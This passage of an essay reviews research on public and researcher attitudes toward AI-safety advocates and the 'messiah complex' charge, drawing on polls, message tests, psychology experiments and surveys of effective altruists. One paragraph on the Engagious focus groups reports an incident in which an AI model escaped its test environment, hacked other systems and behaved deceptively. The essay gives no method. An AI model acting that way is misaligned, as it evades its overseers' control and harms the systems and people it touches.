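The statistic measures how consistently people prefer one item, but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it. The British sample liked longtermism slightly, giving it an average rating of 4.75, above the midpoint of 4. Everyone also rated every item, which encourages comparison, and someone who saw only longtermism might have rated it higher.

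Another result suggests that the public's reaction is hard to predict. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons without revealing the results, and the markets got four wrong. Traders gave a 72% chance that Britons would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

A message test a year later was much less encouraging for campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

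Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

People who work on AI campaigning wrote the paper. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk, and the others are at the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make the theme look bad. But they did have a strategy to recommend, which was to build support for regulation through everyday worries.

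A forced choice shows how strong the messages are relative to one another, but not whether all 18 would move people to act or none would. With three messages to a theme, a single bad one can also lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where the speaker in one message said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's score was about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst.

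No one signed a petition either. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything comparable in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine any of them.

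People like many causes that they will never do anything about, which may explain how AI safety could come top in one set of results and existential risk bottom in another a year later. For example, a person might rate cancer research 6 out of 7 but write to a politician only when the local hospital is about to close.

The two studies also compared different messages. The British pilot compared AI safety with longtermism, effective giving and climate change, and AI safety only had to sound sensible to do well. The American test compared only messages about AI, so a warning of extinction competed with a warning about the reader's job. "AI safety" can also mean almost anything that makes AI safer, including protecting jobs and children, so people can like it without taking a view on extinction. Together, the results suggest that advocates lose support by explaining longtermism and some urgency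 by leading with extinction, while the general idea of making AI safe is popular.

### Newer tests, from 2026

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied language that makes AI sound human. Between January and May, they gave 718 Americans articles about AI in two versions, one with phrases such as "how they think" and one without. The wording made little or no difference to what people thought about AI.

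Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. It changed some of their views, leaving them with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change 37 times better than no change for confidence in testing, and about 147,000 times better for AI's effect on society.

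The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the extinction argument. The sample of 97 was small, and Hou and colleagues compared readers only with themselves before reading. The questions about control and testing also differed before and after, so part of any change could reflect the questions.

The loss of faith in testing should matter to advocates, because someone who reads that AI is dangerous may conclude either that safety work is urgent or that it is hopeless. The packet seems to have made people at least somewhat more pessimistic about testing, which is a common safety measure.

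*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk that March. The speaker, Nate Soares, had resolved as a teenager to save the world, so the audience heard the warning from someone at whom the charge of a messiah complex is aimed. Concern rose among the 89 people whose answers before and after the talk could be matched. However, they had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard the same warning from a different speaker. The survey shows that such a speaker can worry a willing audience, but it didn't measure how he would affect people who chose not to come.

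The most recent test comes closest to comparing a famous messenger with no messenger. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

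In the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed speculative to them now seemed plausible.

The comparison can't establish that facts persuade people better than prophetic warnings do, because the second script also changed an argument about AI making people stupid and added an acknowledgment that the subject sounds like science fiction. Different people may have taken part, and Engagious gives no sample size. Still, an example of something that has happened probably persuades people who don't trust the person issuing the warning. The participants also supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared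 a catastrophe, so for some purposes an advocate may not need to win the argument about extinction.

### How people judge someone who puts strangers first

An AI safety advocate who talks about all humanity, including people not yet born, asks others to care about those furthest from them. Psychologists have studied how people judge someone who lives by that concern.

*Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) described five studies. In the first, participants approved of helping both socially close and socially distant people. In the other four, the helper could do more good by spending resources on distant people instead of someone close, and participants found that less morally acceptable. They also expected the helper's relationships to suffer and were less cooperative with the helper. The published version (2022) keeps the four studies that involve this sacrifice. One of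 them held physical distance constant and still found the effect, so people object to the neglect of a friend or relative rather than to help going overseas.

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found much the same in five online experiments. More than 1,300 people took part, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a ‘Good Samaritan’ Good?*. Participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, but when the helper had to choose between the two, they preferred the person who helped the relative. If the helper's role required impartiality, they preferred the person who chose the stranger.

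Public reaction to an AI safety advocate therefore depends largely on whether people see the advocate as a private person neglecting their family or as something more like a judge. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) examined roles directly in four studies with 2,086 participants. In one story, a grandmother who has won $2,000 must choose between buying mosquito nets for poor families and repairing her grandson's car. In another, an engineer can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or rebuild houses after a flood.

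The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how good the person would be in each role. In the fourth study, participants rated someone who only gave an opinion on such a case.

| Role | First study: chose family | First study: chose strangers | Fourth study: chose family | Fourth study: chose strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 5.38 | 4.54 |
| Spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 5.28 | 4.31 |
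| Boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| US president | 4.53 | 5.13 | 4.16 | 4.43 |

People who put strangers first were rated about a point lower as a friend or spouse. As a president, they were rated higher in the first study, which had 192 participants, but their lead in the fourth was small enough to be chance. These results suggest that impartial concern doesn't hurt a public figure's ratings and might help them a little.

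That's fairly good news for advocates, since most listeners aren't considering one as a spouse. The penalty could matter more inside the field, where people choose each other as colleagues and housemates. It also requires somebody close to lose out, and taking a job in AI safety doesn't usually deprive a relative of anything. The penalty would be more likely to apply if an advocate had stopped visiting their grandmother because they believed the world was about to end.

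It is less certain whether the disapproval changes how people behave. When Everett and colleagues had participants play a game in which both players gain by cooperating, 71% cooperated with a partner who favoured strangers and 72% with one who favoured family. But when participants could choose a partner, 62% preferred the one who favoured family. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, however, reports three experiments with 1,378 people in which participants cooperated less with an impartial helper. They saw such a helper as colder, which explained the effect better than doubts about competence did.

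Seeming cold may also be a problem for people who reason in numbers. Across seven studies, *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) found that participants judged donors who weigh up cost-effectiveness to be less moral, and less appealing as company, than donors moved by empathy. Participants could predict this, and when researchers drew attention to participants' own reputations, they leaned towards causes that stir more empathy and do less good. An argument for AI safety based on 10^16 future lives appeals very little to empathy, so it could make an advocate look bad even if they never claim to be a saviour.

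All these studies record strangers' first impressions, which may be wrong. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied people who know impartial altruists well. These people did not describe worse relationships, and they were similarly altruistic themselves. Impartial altruists may simply find friends who don't mind, which would not help a campaign that has to win over everybody else.

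### Vegetarians, activists and people who boast

During the 2010 quarrel over the Singularity Institute, a commenter compared the irritation Yudkowsky caused to the anger vegetarians provoke. Two psychologists published experiments on that anger in 2011.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, first asked 47 meat-eating students to write down three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "crazy". The students saw a moral difference of only 0.32 points on a seven-point scale between vegetarians and other people, but they expected vegetarians to see a difference of 2.89 points. The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

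To test whether expecting to be judged causes the dislike, Minson and Monin changed the position of four questions for another 255 students. Half considered how vegetarians would judge their morals before rating vegetarians, and the rest rated them first. Considering the judgment first lowered the ratings by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect from a small manipulation.

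Results from the same students give little support to the idea that dislike of a speaker spreads to the cause. Those who had first imagined being judged were harsher about vegetarians but, if anything, slightly less attached to eating meat (4.92 against 5.15). The difference in attachment to meat was statistically significant only after Minson and Monin adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians. They suggest that students who had already insulted vegetarians felt less need to defend eating meat. Within each group, though, the students who disliked vegetarians most were also the keenest on meat. A survey would have shown only this second pattern, making it look as though the dislike was hurting the cause.

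AI safety advocates don't usually imply that their listeners are behaving badly, because most listeners aren't building AI. The vegetarian studies probably apply much better to machine-learning researchers. Someone who has spent ten years improving AI systems and hears that this work might kill everyone has good reason to expect a moral judgment. No experiment has tested whether the effect carries over, but if it does, it should be strongest among the people whose help AI safety most needs.

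Nadia Bashir and colleagues tested whether a messenger can make a message less persuasive. In their pilot studies, people described typical feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. *Haters* (2013), from the University of Toronto, describes an experiment in which 89 students read about a writer and then read an article on women's rights that they believed she had written. All the students read the same article, but some were told that the writer was a typical feminist, some that she was an atypical one, and the rest were told nothing about her feminism.

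*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that students were less inclined to do anything for women's rights if they thought the article they read was by a typical feminist rather than an untypical one. The typical feminist went to rallies, while the untypical one held social events to raise money. The researchers' analysis suggested that the stereotype accounted for the drop. They found the same pattern among 140 American adults when the activist was an environmentalist. These adults were also put off because they didn't want to associate with such a person.

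This is the best experimental support for the theory that multifoliaterose proposed in 2010, but it is rather weak. With 89 students in three groups, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, around three-quarters of a standard deviation, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The students also reported only their intentions, a few minutes after reading. Feminists who go to rallies fit an old stereotype, while AI safety researchers face a different one, probably closer to an arrogant programmer than to an unwashed protester. Campaigners who demonstrate outside AI companies might attract both.

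Research on boasting relates more closely to the charge of a messiah complex. In *The Hubris Hypothesis*, Hoorens reports seven experiments in which participants judged people who made different claims about themselves. Participants responded badly to "I am better than others", but not to "I am good" or "I am better than I used to be". They disliked the comparison with others because they took it to mean that the speaker had a low opinion of other people, and especially of the participants themselves.

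In two follow-up experiments, Van Damme, Hoorens and Sedikides (2015) found that people who openly claimed to be better than others seemed less warm than people who only claimed to be good, but no less competent. A listener might therefore dislike an AI safety researcher and still believe that the researcher understands AI. That would limit the damage to the warning, since listeners need competence from someone describing a technical danger. Warmth probably matters more when the same person asks for money or offers a job.

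The findings on boasting also suggest that statements are more likely to cause trouble when they compare the speaker with other people. "This problem matters enormously and I work on it" makes no such comparison, but Yudkowsky's remark that he knew of no one else who could take over his project does, and a listener who works in AI could easily feel included in it. However, the boasts in these experiments were about ordinary qualities, and nobody's survival depended on them. When lives are at stake, people may be more forgiving, as they may be of a surgeon who announces that she is the only one in the building who can operate. They may also find a claim to be saving humanity so much bigger than ordinary boasting that they stop listening.

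### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a speaker's claim to personal importance while keeping the warning about AI the same. Hoes and Gilardi changed the danger that people read about, and Engagious replaced well-known executives with an event. Bashir and colleagues used a suitable design, attributing the same article to different authors, but they studied other causes, and no author claimed to be indispensable. Hoorens studied claims of personal importance, but not by people advocating a cause.

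The experiment would be cheap to run, using one warning from one invented researcher, with and without a claim to be among the few people who can solve the problem. In a third version, the researcher could instead say that many people are working on it. If the claim to importance had as large an effect as the imagined moral judgment did on Minson and Monin's students, about 140 people per version would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take nearly 1,600 per version, so even a three-version test would be about the size of Hoes and Gilardi's June study.

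An experiment on this framing would have to ask readers separately whether they like the researcher, believe the warning and would support a law. Minson and Monin's second experiment gives some reason to doubt the 2010 critics' assumption that all three fall together.

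## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Before September 2026, few Americans had heard of the people critics accuse of a messiah complex, although many already feared that AI might destroy humanity. AI researchers are much more likely to know the advocates and their writing, so a bad impression could do more harm among them. But there are fewer surveys of researchers, and they are harder to interpret.

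### How many people know the movement

Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 American adults from July to September 2024, tested awareness of effective altruism. Respondents first saw a list of terms and picked the ones they had heard of. The researchers estimated that 12% of adults would pick "Effective Altruism", but 8% would pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term they had invented. People who said they understood effective altruism then had to explain it. The share of adults who knew what it was came to 1–2% on a generous reading of these explanations and less than 1% on a strict reading.

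About 5% said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than said so of the invented term. About 2% recognised the names of Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, roughly as many as recognised Jim Spacer, a made-up name. About one adult in five had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

A second wave of about 5,600 adults, surveyed between February and April 2025, gave similar results. Rethink Priorities found that, among people who knew what effective altruism was, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. If only 1–2% of the sample knew of the movement, these percentages are based on roughly 50 to 110 people.

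In 2024, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of its critics in the sample, so there were at most 17 critics. In 2025, people who had heard of FTX also rated effective altruism lower than those who had not (4.4 against 5.6 among those who passed the strict test). This suggests that a donor's fraud damaged the movement's reputation more than any claim to be saving the world, though Rethink Priorities notes that some critics may have already disliked the movement and cited FTX as a convenient example.

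The researchers also described effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. However, the description mentioned evidence, cost-effective charities and "risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence", but not extinction or anyone's special role in preventing it.

These national figures probably understate how much the movement's reputation matters. *Pulse 2024*, a forum version of the first report, says that awareness could average over 10% at elite American universities, where many future officials, journalists and AI researchers study. Both waves also predate the White House's attacks on effective altruists, which began in September 2026 and presumably gave many people an unflattering introduction to the name.

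### What people say about extinction

The share of Americans who fear extinction by AI depends heavily on the question asked. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a March 2026 question about whether any technology would destroy humanity.

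Two more polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. The research firm Public First conducted one for Politico five days later, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and the Polish site Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reported the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month.

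| Poll | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 (1,770 adults) | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| Politico and Public First, September 13–15, 2026 (2,064 adults) | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none |
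| Quinnipiac, September 24–27, 2026 (1,202 adults) | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The 41% and 73% figures come from differently worded questions, so they don't show a jump in six months. Far more people can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that it will end the human race, and someone who puts the risk at 1% may well be concerned about it. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought the wording of an earlier YouGov question about concern probably biased the answers.

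People also readily agree that many things might wipe out humanity. In an older YouGov poll that asked about nine possible causes, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion.

Answers to questions that pollsters repeated with the same wording changed little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With a sample of that size, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Yet 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the warnings had reached most people.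 Neither repeated question mentions extinction, and someone could have become more afraid of it without changing their answers.

Much of the worry about AI, and of the support for regulating it, predates Coxon. Pulse found that the share of adults who never worried about AI fell from 27% in April 2023 to 19% in the summer of 2024. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adults that ended on April 2, 2026, 75% wanted more regulation of AI. In June, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that concern was still rising among young adults, who worried about losing jobs.

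Many people who accept the warning don't treat it as urgent. In the 2024 Pulse survey, respondents agreed more strongly that AI could seriously endanger humanity than that companies should develop it as fast as possible. But they ranked AI risk in the bottom half of ten causes by importance, well behind cancer research, and 60% worried about AI only a little or not at all. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* saw the same pattern with climate change, where over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed but support for green parties had not surged.

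### Trust in the people who warn

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. The same poll found 73% concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of respondents must have distrusted the leaders and still taken the threat seriously.

Distrust of AI companies' motives may add to public worry about AI. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers. Someone who believes this could dismiss an executive's warning as hype, or could conclude that the technology is dangerous and that the companies can't be trusted with it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, is more consistent with the second reaction. Most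 respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and they tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves.

None of these results measures trust in safety advocates who don't build AI, such as the staff of MIRI or PauseAI. A question about company leaders doesn't separate the people who give the warning from those it is aimed at. The September polls also reported how many people doubted the risk, but not why. The 22% in Politico's poll who saw little or no risk of AI destroying humanity might have thought the advocates were vain, or that computers can simply be switched off.

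### AI researchers

A technical background doesn't seem to make people much less worried. In YouGov's March poll, 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. However, most people who have worked in the industry have probably never done AI research.

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In its third survey, half of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. These estimates include outcomes in which everyone survives but humanity loses control of its future.

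Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival.

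His refusal is evidence that the reputation of people who fear extinction can put off a senior researcher. Refusals like his may also have skewed the survey. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, or about one in seven. If researchers who dislike talk of doom were more likely to decline, the survey overstates concern in the field. But people who find the subject important may also have been too busy to answer, and nobody knows which group was larger.

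Researchers may also dismiss the warning because they don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their objections to AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

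Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the field's main arguments, which holds that a machine with almost any goal could seek power. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining their basic concepts. This is sensible, but the correlation doesn't show that explanations would change minds, because people who think a danger is silly have little reason to read about it. The survey also doesn't show why the experts hadn't encountered the arguments. Yudkowsky's manner may have put them off, or they may never have come across his work, because so much of it appeared on web forums. A survey could help separate these explanations by asking unconcerned researchers whether they had heard of him and what they thought of him.

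### What critics argue at length

Long interviews let critics explain themselves more fully. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Two language models separately summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each summary into chains, each consisting of a conclusion and its supporting premises. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He argues that AI systems will keep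 modifying themselves and that humanity gets no second chance after an extinction. The models added the premise that no complex software stays free of bugs forever.

The podcast contained 209 conclusions about extinction, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic chains of reasoning with pessimistic ones to find where they contradicted each other. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards.

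The models also grouped chains that rely on the same causal story. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another 19 chains were arguments that precaution is premature or misdirected.

| Argument that precaution is premature or misdirected | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
| Other catastrophes are more credible | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | 4 |
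| Claims of doom are invalid speculation | 2 |
| Superintelligence is too far off to be urgent | 2 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | 2 |
| The comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong | 1 |
| Extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by biological means | 1 |
| Fear of AI reflects status anxiety | 1 |
| Belief in doom resembles a religion | 1 |

In the chain about status anxiety, a speaker argues that prominent men in science try to suppress AI because they are used to being the smartest people around and a smarter machine threatens their standing. This differs somewhat from the charge of a messiah complex, since a man can fear losing his rank without believing he was chosen to save anyone. The argument in the chain about religion, that believers invent a mechanism for doom when asked for one, is closer to what Émile Torres and other critics say.

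Speakers in four of the 19 chains, including the two who blamed fiction, tried to explain the fear instead of answering the argument. Six pessimists did something similar when they argued that complacency and denial delay safety work, partly because researchers find the risks too unsettling to face.

One chain from one speaker shows that somebody made the argument, but it is little evidence of how many critics believe it. The 87 optimistic conclusions are not a random sample of what critics say, because Fridman chose the guests and some guests contributed several conclusions. Even if they were, a single occurrence would be compatible with a true share of up to about 6%.

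The method is also likely to miss remarks about character. The models kept only what guests said about AI's risks and effects, so they would have dropped a joke about Yudkowsky's ego unless the guest used it to support a conclusion. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the models handled the summaries well. The students didn't check the chains against the full interviews, so they wouldn't have noticed a joke that the summaries left out.

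The investor Marc Andreessen's remarks show how much the setting can affect what critics say. On the podcast, he argued that claims of extinction by AI can't be tested and contradict themselves. He called such claims "unfalsifiable religious speculation", but his conclusion was about their scientific merit, so someone counting arguments would classify his reasoning differently from someone counting insults. He used the phrase "apocalypse cult" later, in the political fight over AI. Critics who give reasons in a three-hour interview may talk about their opponents' motives elsewhere.

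### Why the trend is hard to explain

Many members of the public believe the warning, but few of them knew much about the movement behind it. Researchers are in a better position to judge the advocates, and Dietterich's refusal suggests that the doomer reputation hurts the advocates' standing with them. But the objections on the podcast are mostly about how AI will develop. If many people in either group reject the warning because they think its advocates are vain, these surveys would mostly have missed them.

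Changes over time don't settle the matter either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. An advocate could take credit for the rise among liberals, and a critic could blame apocalyptic talk for the lack of one among conservatives. But over those three years AI also became far more capable, many more people began to fear for their jobs, and Trump returned to the White House and sided with developers who wanted to move fast.

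The partisan gap seems to have opened before Trump's attacks in September 2026. In the 2024 Pulse survey, Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk about equally important. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. The two questions differed, so the timing is approximate.

The September polls differ on how wide the partisan gap had become. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

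Experience with AI may explain part of the rise. In the older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This may be because younger people both use AI more and worry more, or because using AI makes the danger easier to believe. If using AI does have that effect, concern would have grown as AI spread even if no advocate had talked about saving the world.

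## Who joins the field and which causes they leave

Critics charge that talk of saving the world attracts unusual recruits and draws people and money away from nearer causes. Both charges depend on what a few thousand members of the field and their donors do, so surveys of the public can't test them. The evidence comes from surveys of members, studies of recruitment and grant records.

### How a call to save the world selects people

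A job that might prevent extinction appeals both to people who want to do as much good as possible and to people who want to be important. Even if the framing strongly favours self-important people, they can remain a minority of those who join. Suppose that 5,000 people in a population of 100,000 want to be saviours, and the field recruits 20 of them and 95 of the other 95,000. The would-be saviours are four times as likely to join, but they make up only 17% of the recruits. A critic who meets several of them could describe them accurately but be wrong to assume that they are typical of the field.

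The same framing can put off people who would have been useful. Arguments for working on AI have often started with the huge number of people who might live in the future. A woman of 35 who thinks AI may kill her before she is 60 doesn't need that argument, and if she finds it silly, she may decide the field isn't for her. Someone who came to effective altruism to help poor families may leave if told that poverty matters little compared with extinction.

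Brian Berkey, who teaches ethics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lived on cheap ramen as a student so he could give money to the poor. He told 34th Street Magazine that from a longtermist perspective global poverty becomes "a rounding error". He fears that effective altruism may attract only "a narrow circle of people" who want to think about AI.

For a May 2024 report in the *EA Survey* series, effective altruists were asked whether they would have joined the movement if it had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. At least probably, said 57.2%, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have. The survey covered only people who had joined, so it can't show how many others the movement's causes had put off.

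A framing can also change people's minds, which makes selection hard to measure. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, showed some participants ten minutes of a lecture by William MacAskill. The viewers then scored higher on longtermist belief than a control group, by 0.43 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. In the second experiment they also gave more of a possible $10 to a longtermist fund. The control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead of watching a different lecture, so some viewers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Still, if ten minutes can move people that far, we can infer little about what members believed when they joined from what they believe after five years in the movement.

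Caring about the far future doesn't seem to be enough to make people worry about AI. In a study of 903 members of the public, Syropoulos and colleagues found that longtermist belief was associated with concern about other extinction threats but not about AI. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that among effective altruists, it was associated with giving priority to AI. Effective altruists probably learned to connect the two from the movement, or joined because they already connected them.

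### What surveys of members measure

The 2024 survey of effective altruists had 2,078 respondents. About 69% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25.

In a 2024 survey, alignment researchers were younger and more often men than effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of the researchers and about 250 of the effective altruists, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the researchers were under 30, and 84% were men, compared with 60% of the effective altruists. Men earn roughly four in five American computer science degrees, so a field that hires programmers would be mostly male even without the "save the world" framing.

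AE Studio also gave both groups standard psychological questionnaires. The researchers scored higher than the general public on extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). They valued compassion less and liberty more than the effective altruists did. Fewer than 15% of either group showed a strong appetite for risk.

AE Studio describes no questionnaire that measures grandiosity or a wish to be important. Psychologists usually associate a grandiose self-image with being outgoing, disagreeable and not very anxious. The alignment researchers were outgoing, but they were also more anxious than the public and about as agreeable. This is weak evidence against the charge, since a group's average can hide a grandiose minority. Personality results for these groups also vary between surveys. AE Studio found that effective altruists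 scored higher than the public on neuroticism, but in a 2018 survey male effective altruists scored lower.

The HEXACO personality questionnaire offers a better test because it measures honesty-humility, and people who score low on this trait tend to feel entitled and superior. In a discussion of *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA*, someone who had worked with the movement's survey data guessed that the trait would correlate with involvement, presumably because members would be more modest than average. Giving the questionnaire to alignment researchers and to other programmers of the same age would be an inexpensive way to check.

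The closest thing to a measure of self-importance comes from a study of 542 members of the public. Syropoulos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between longtermist belief and concern about one's legacy, including being remembered by future generations. Concern about legacy therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in longtermist belief. Concern about legacy correlated more strongly (0.47) with "expansive altruism", a willingness to make sacrifices for distant strangers. People who care about their legacy may be drawn to many kinds of ambitious altruism, including providing malaria nets.

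In another of their studies, with 1,098 people, those who scored higher on longtermist belief felt more responsible for humanity's long-term survival. They also assigned more responsibility to their government, international agencies and everyone in the world, so they didn't single out their own role as someone with a messiah complex presumably would. However, probably few of them worked on AI safety.

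Pedersen and Moss report that the higher the priority members gave to AI risks, the more they tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Critics might see this as arrogance, and they may be right. But in 2024 few mainstream institutions ranked extinction by AI among the world's top problems, so almost anyone who did had to disagree with the experts about something.

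Effective altruists also seem to think their movement is more elitist than it is, and if they misjudge it, outsiders probably do too. AE Studio asked them which single quality makes a person most effective, and which one they thought the community would choose. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how many others would pick high intelligence, and underestimated support for a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills.

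### How students enter the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues ask how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing ideas reinforce each other. For example, a prize for the best answer to a question about AI can attract newcomers, who learn from it which questions the community cares about.

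Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the usual path with an invented computer science student who wants to use the subject ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading papers on making them safer. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a path that real people take. The example shows how the community can shape a career, but not how many students follow this path or what they would have done instead. The student also doesn't leave a charity to enter the field.

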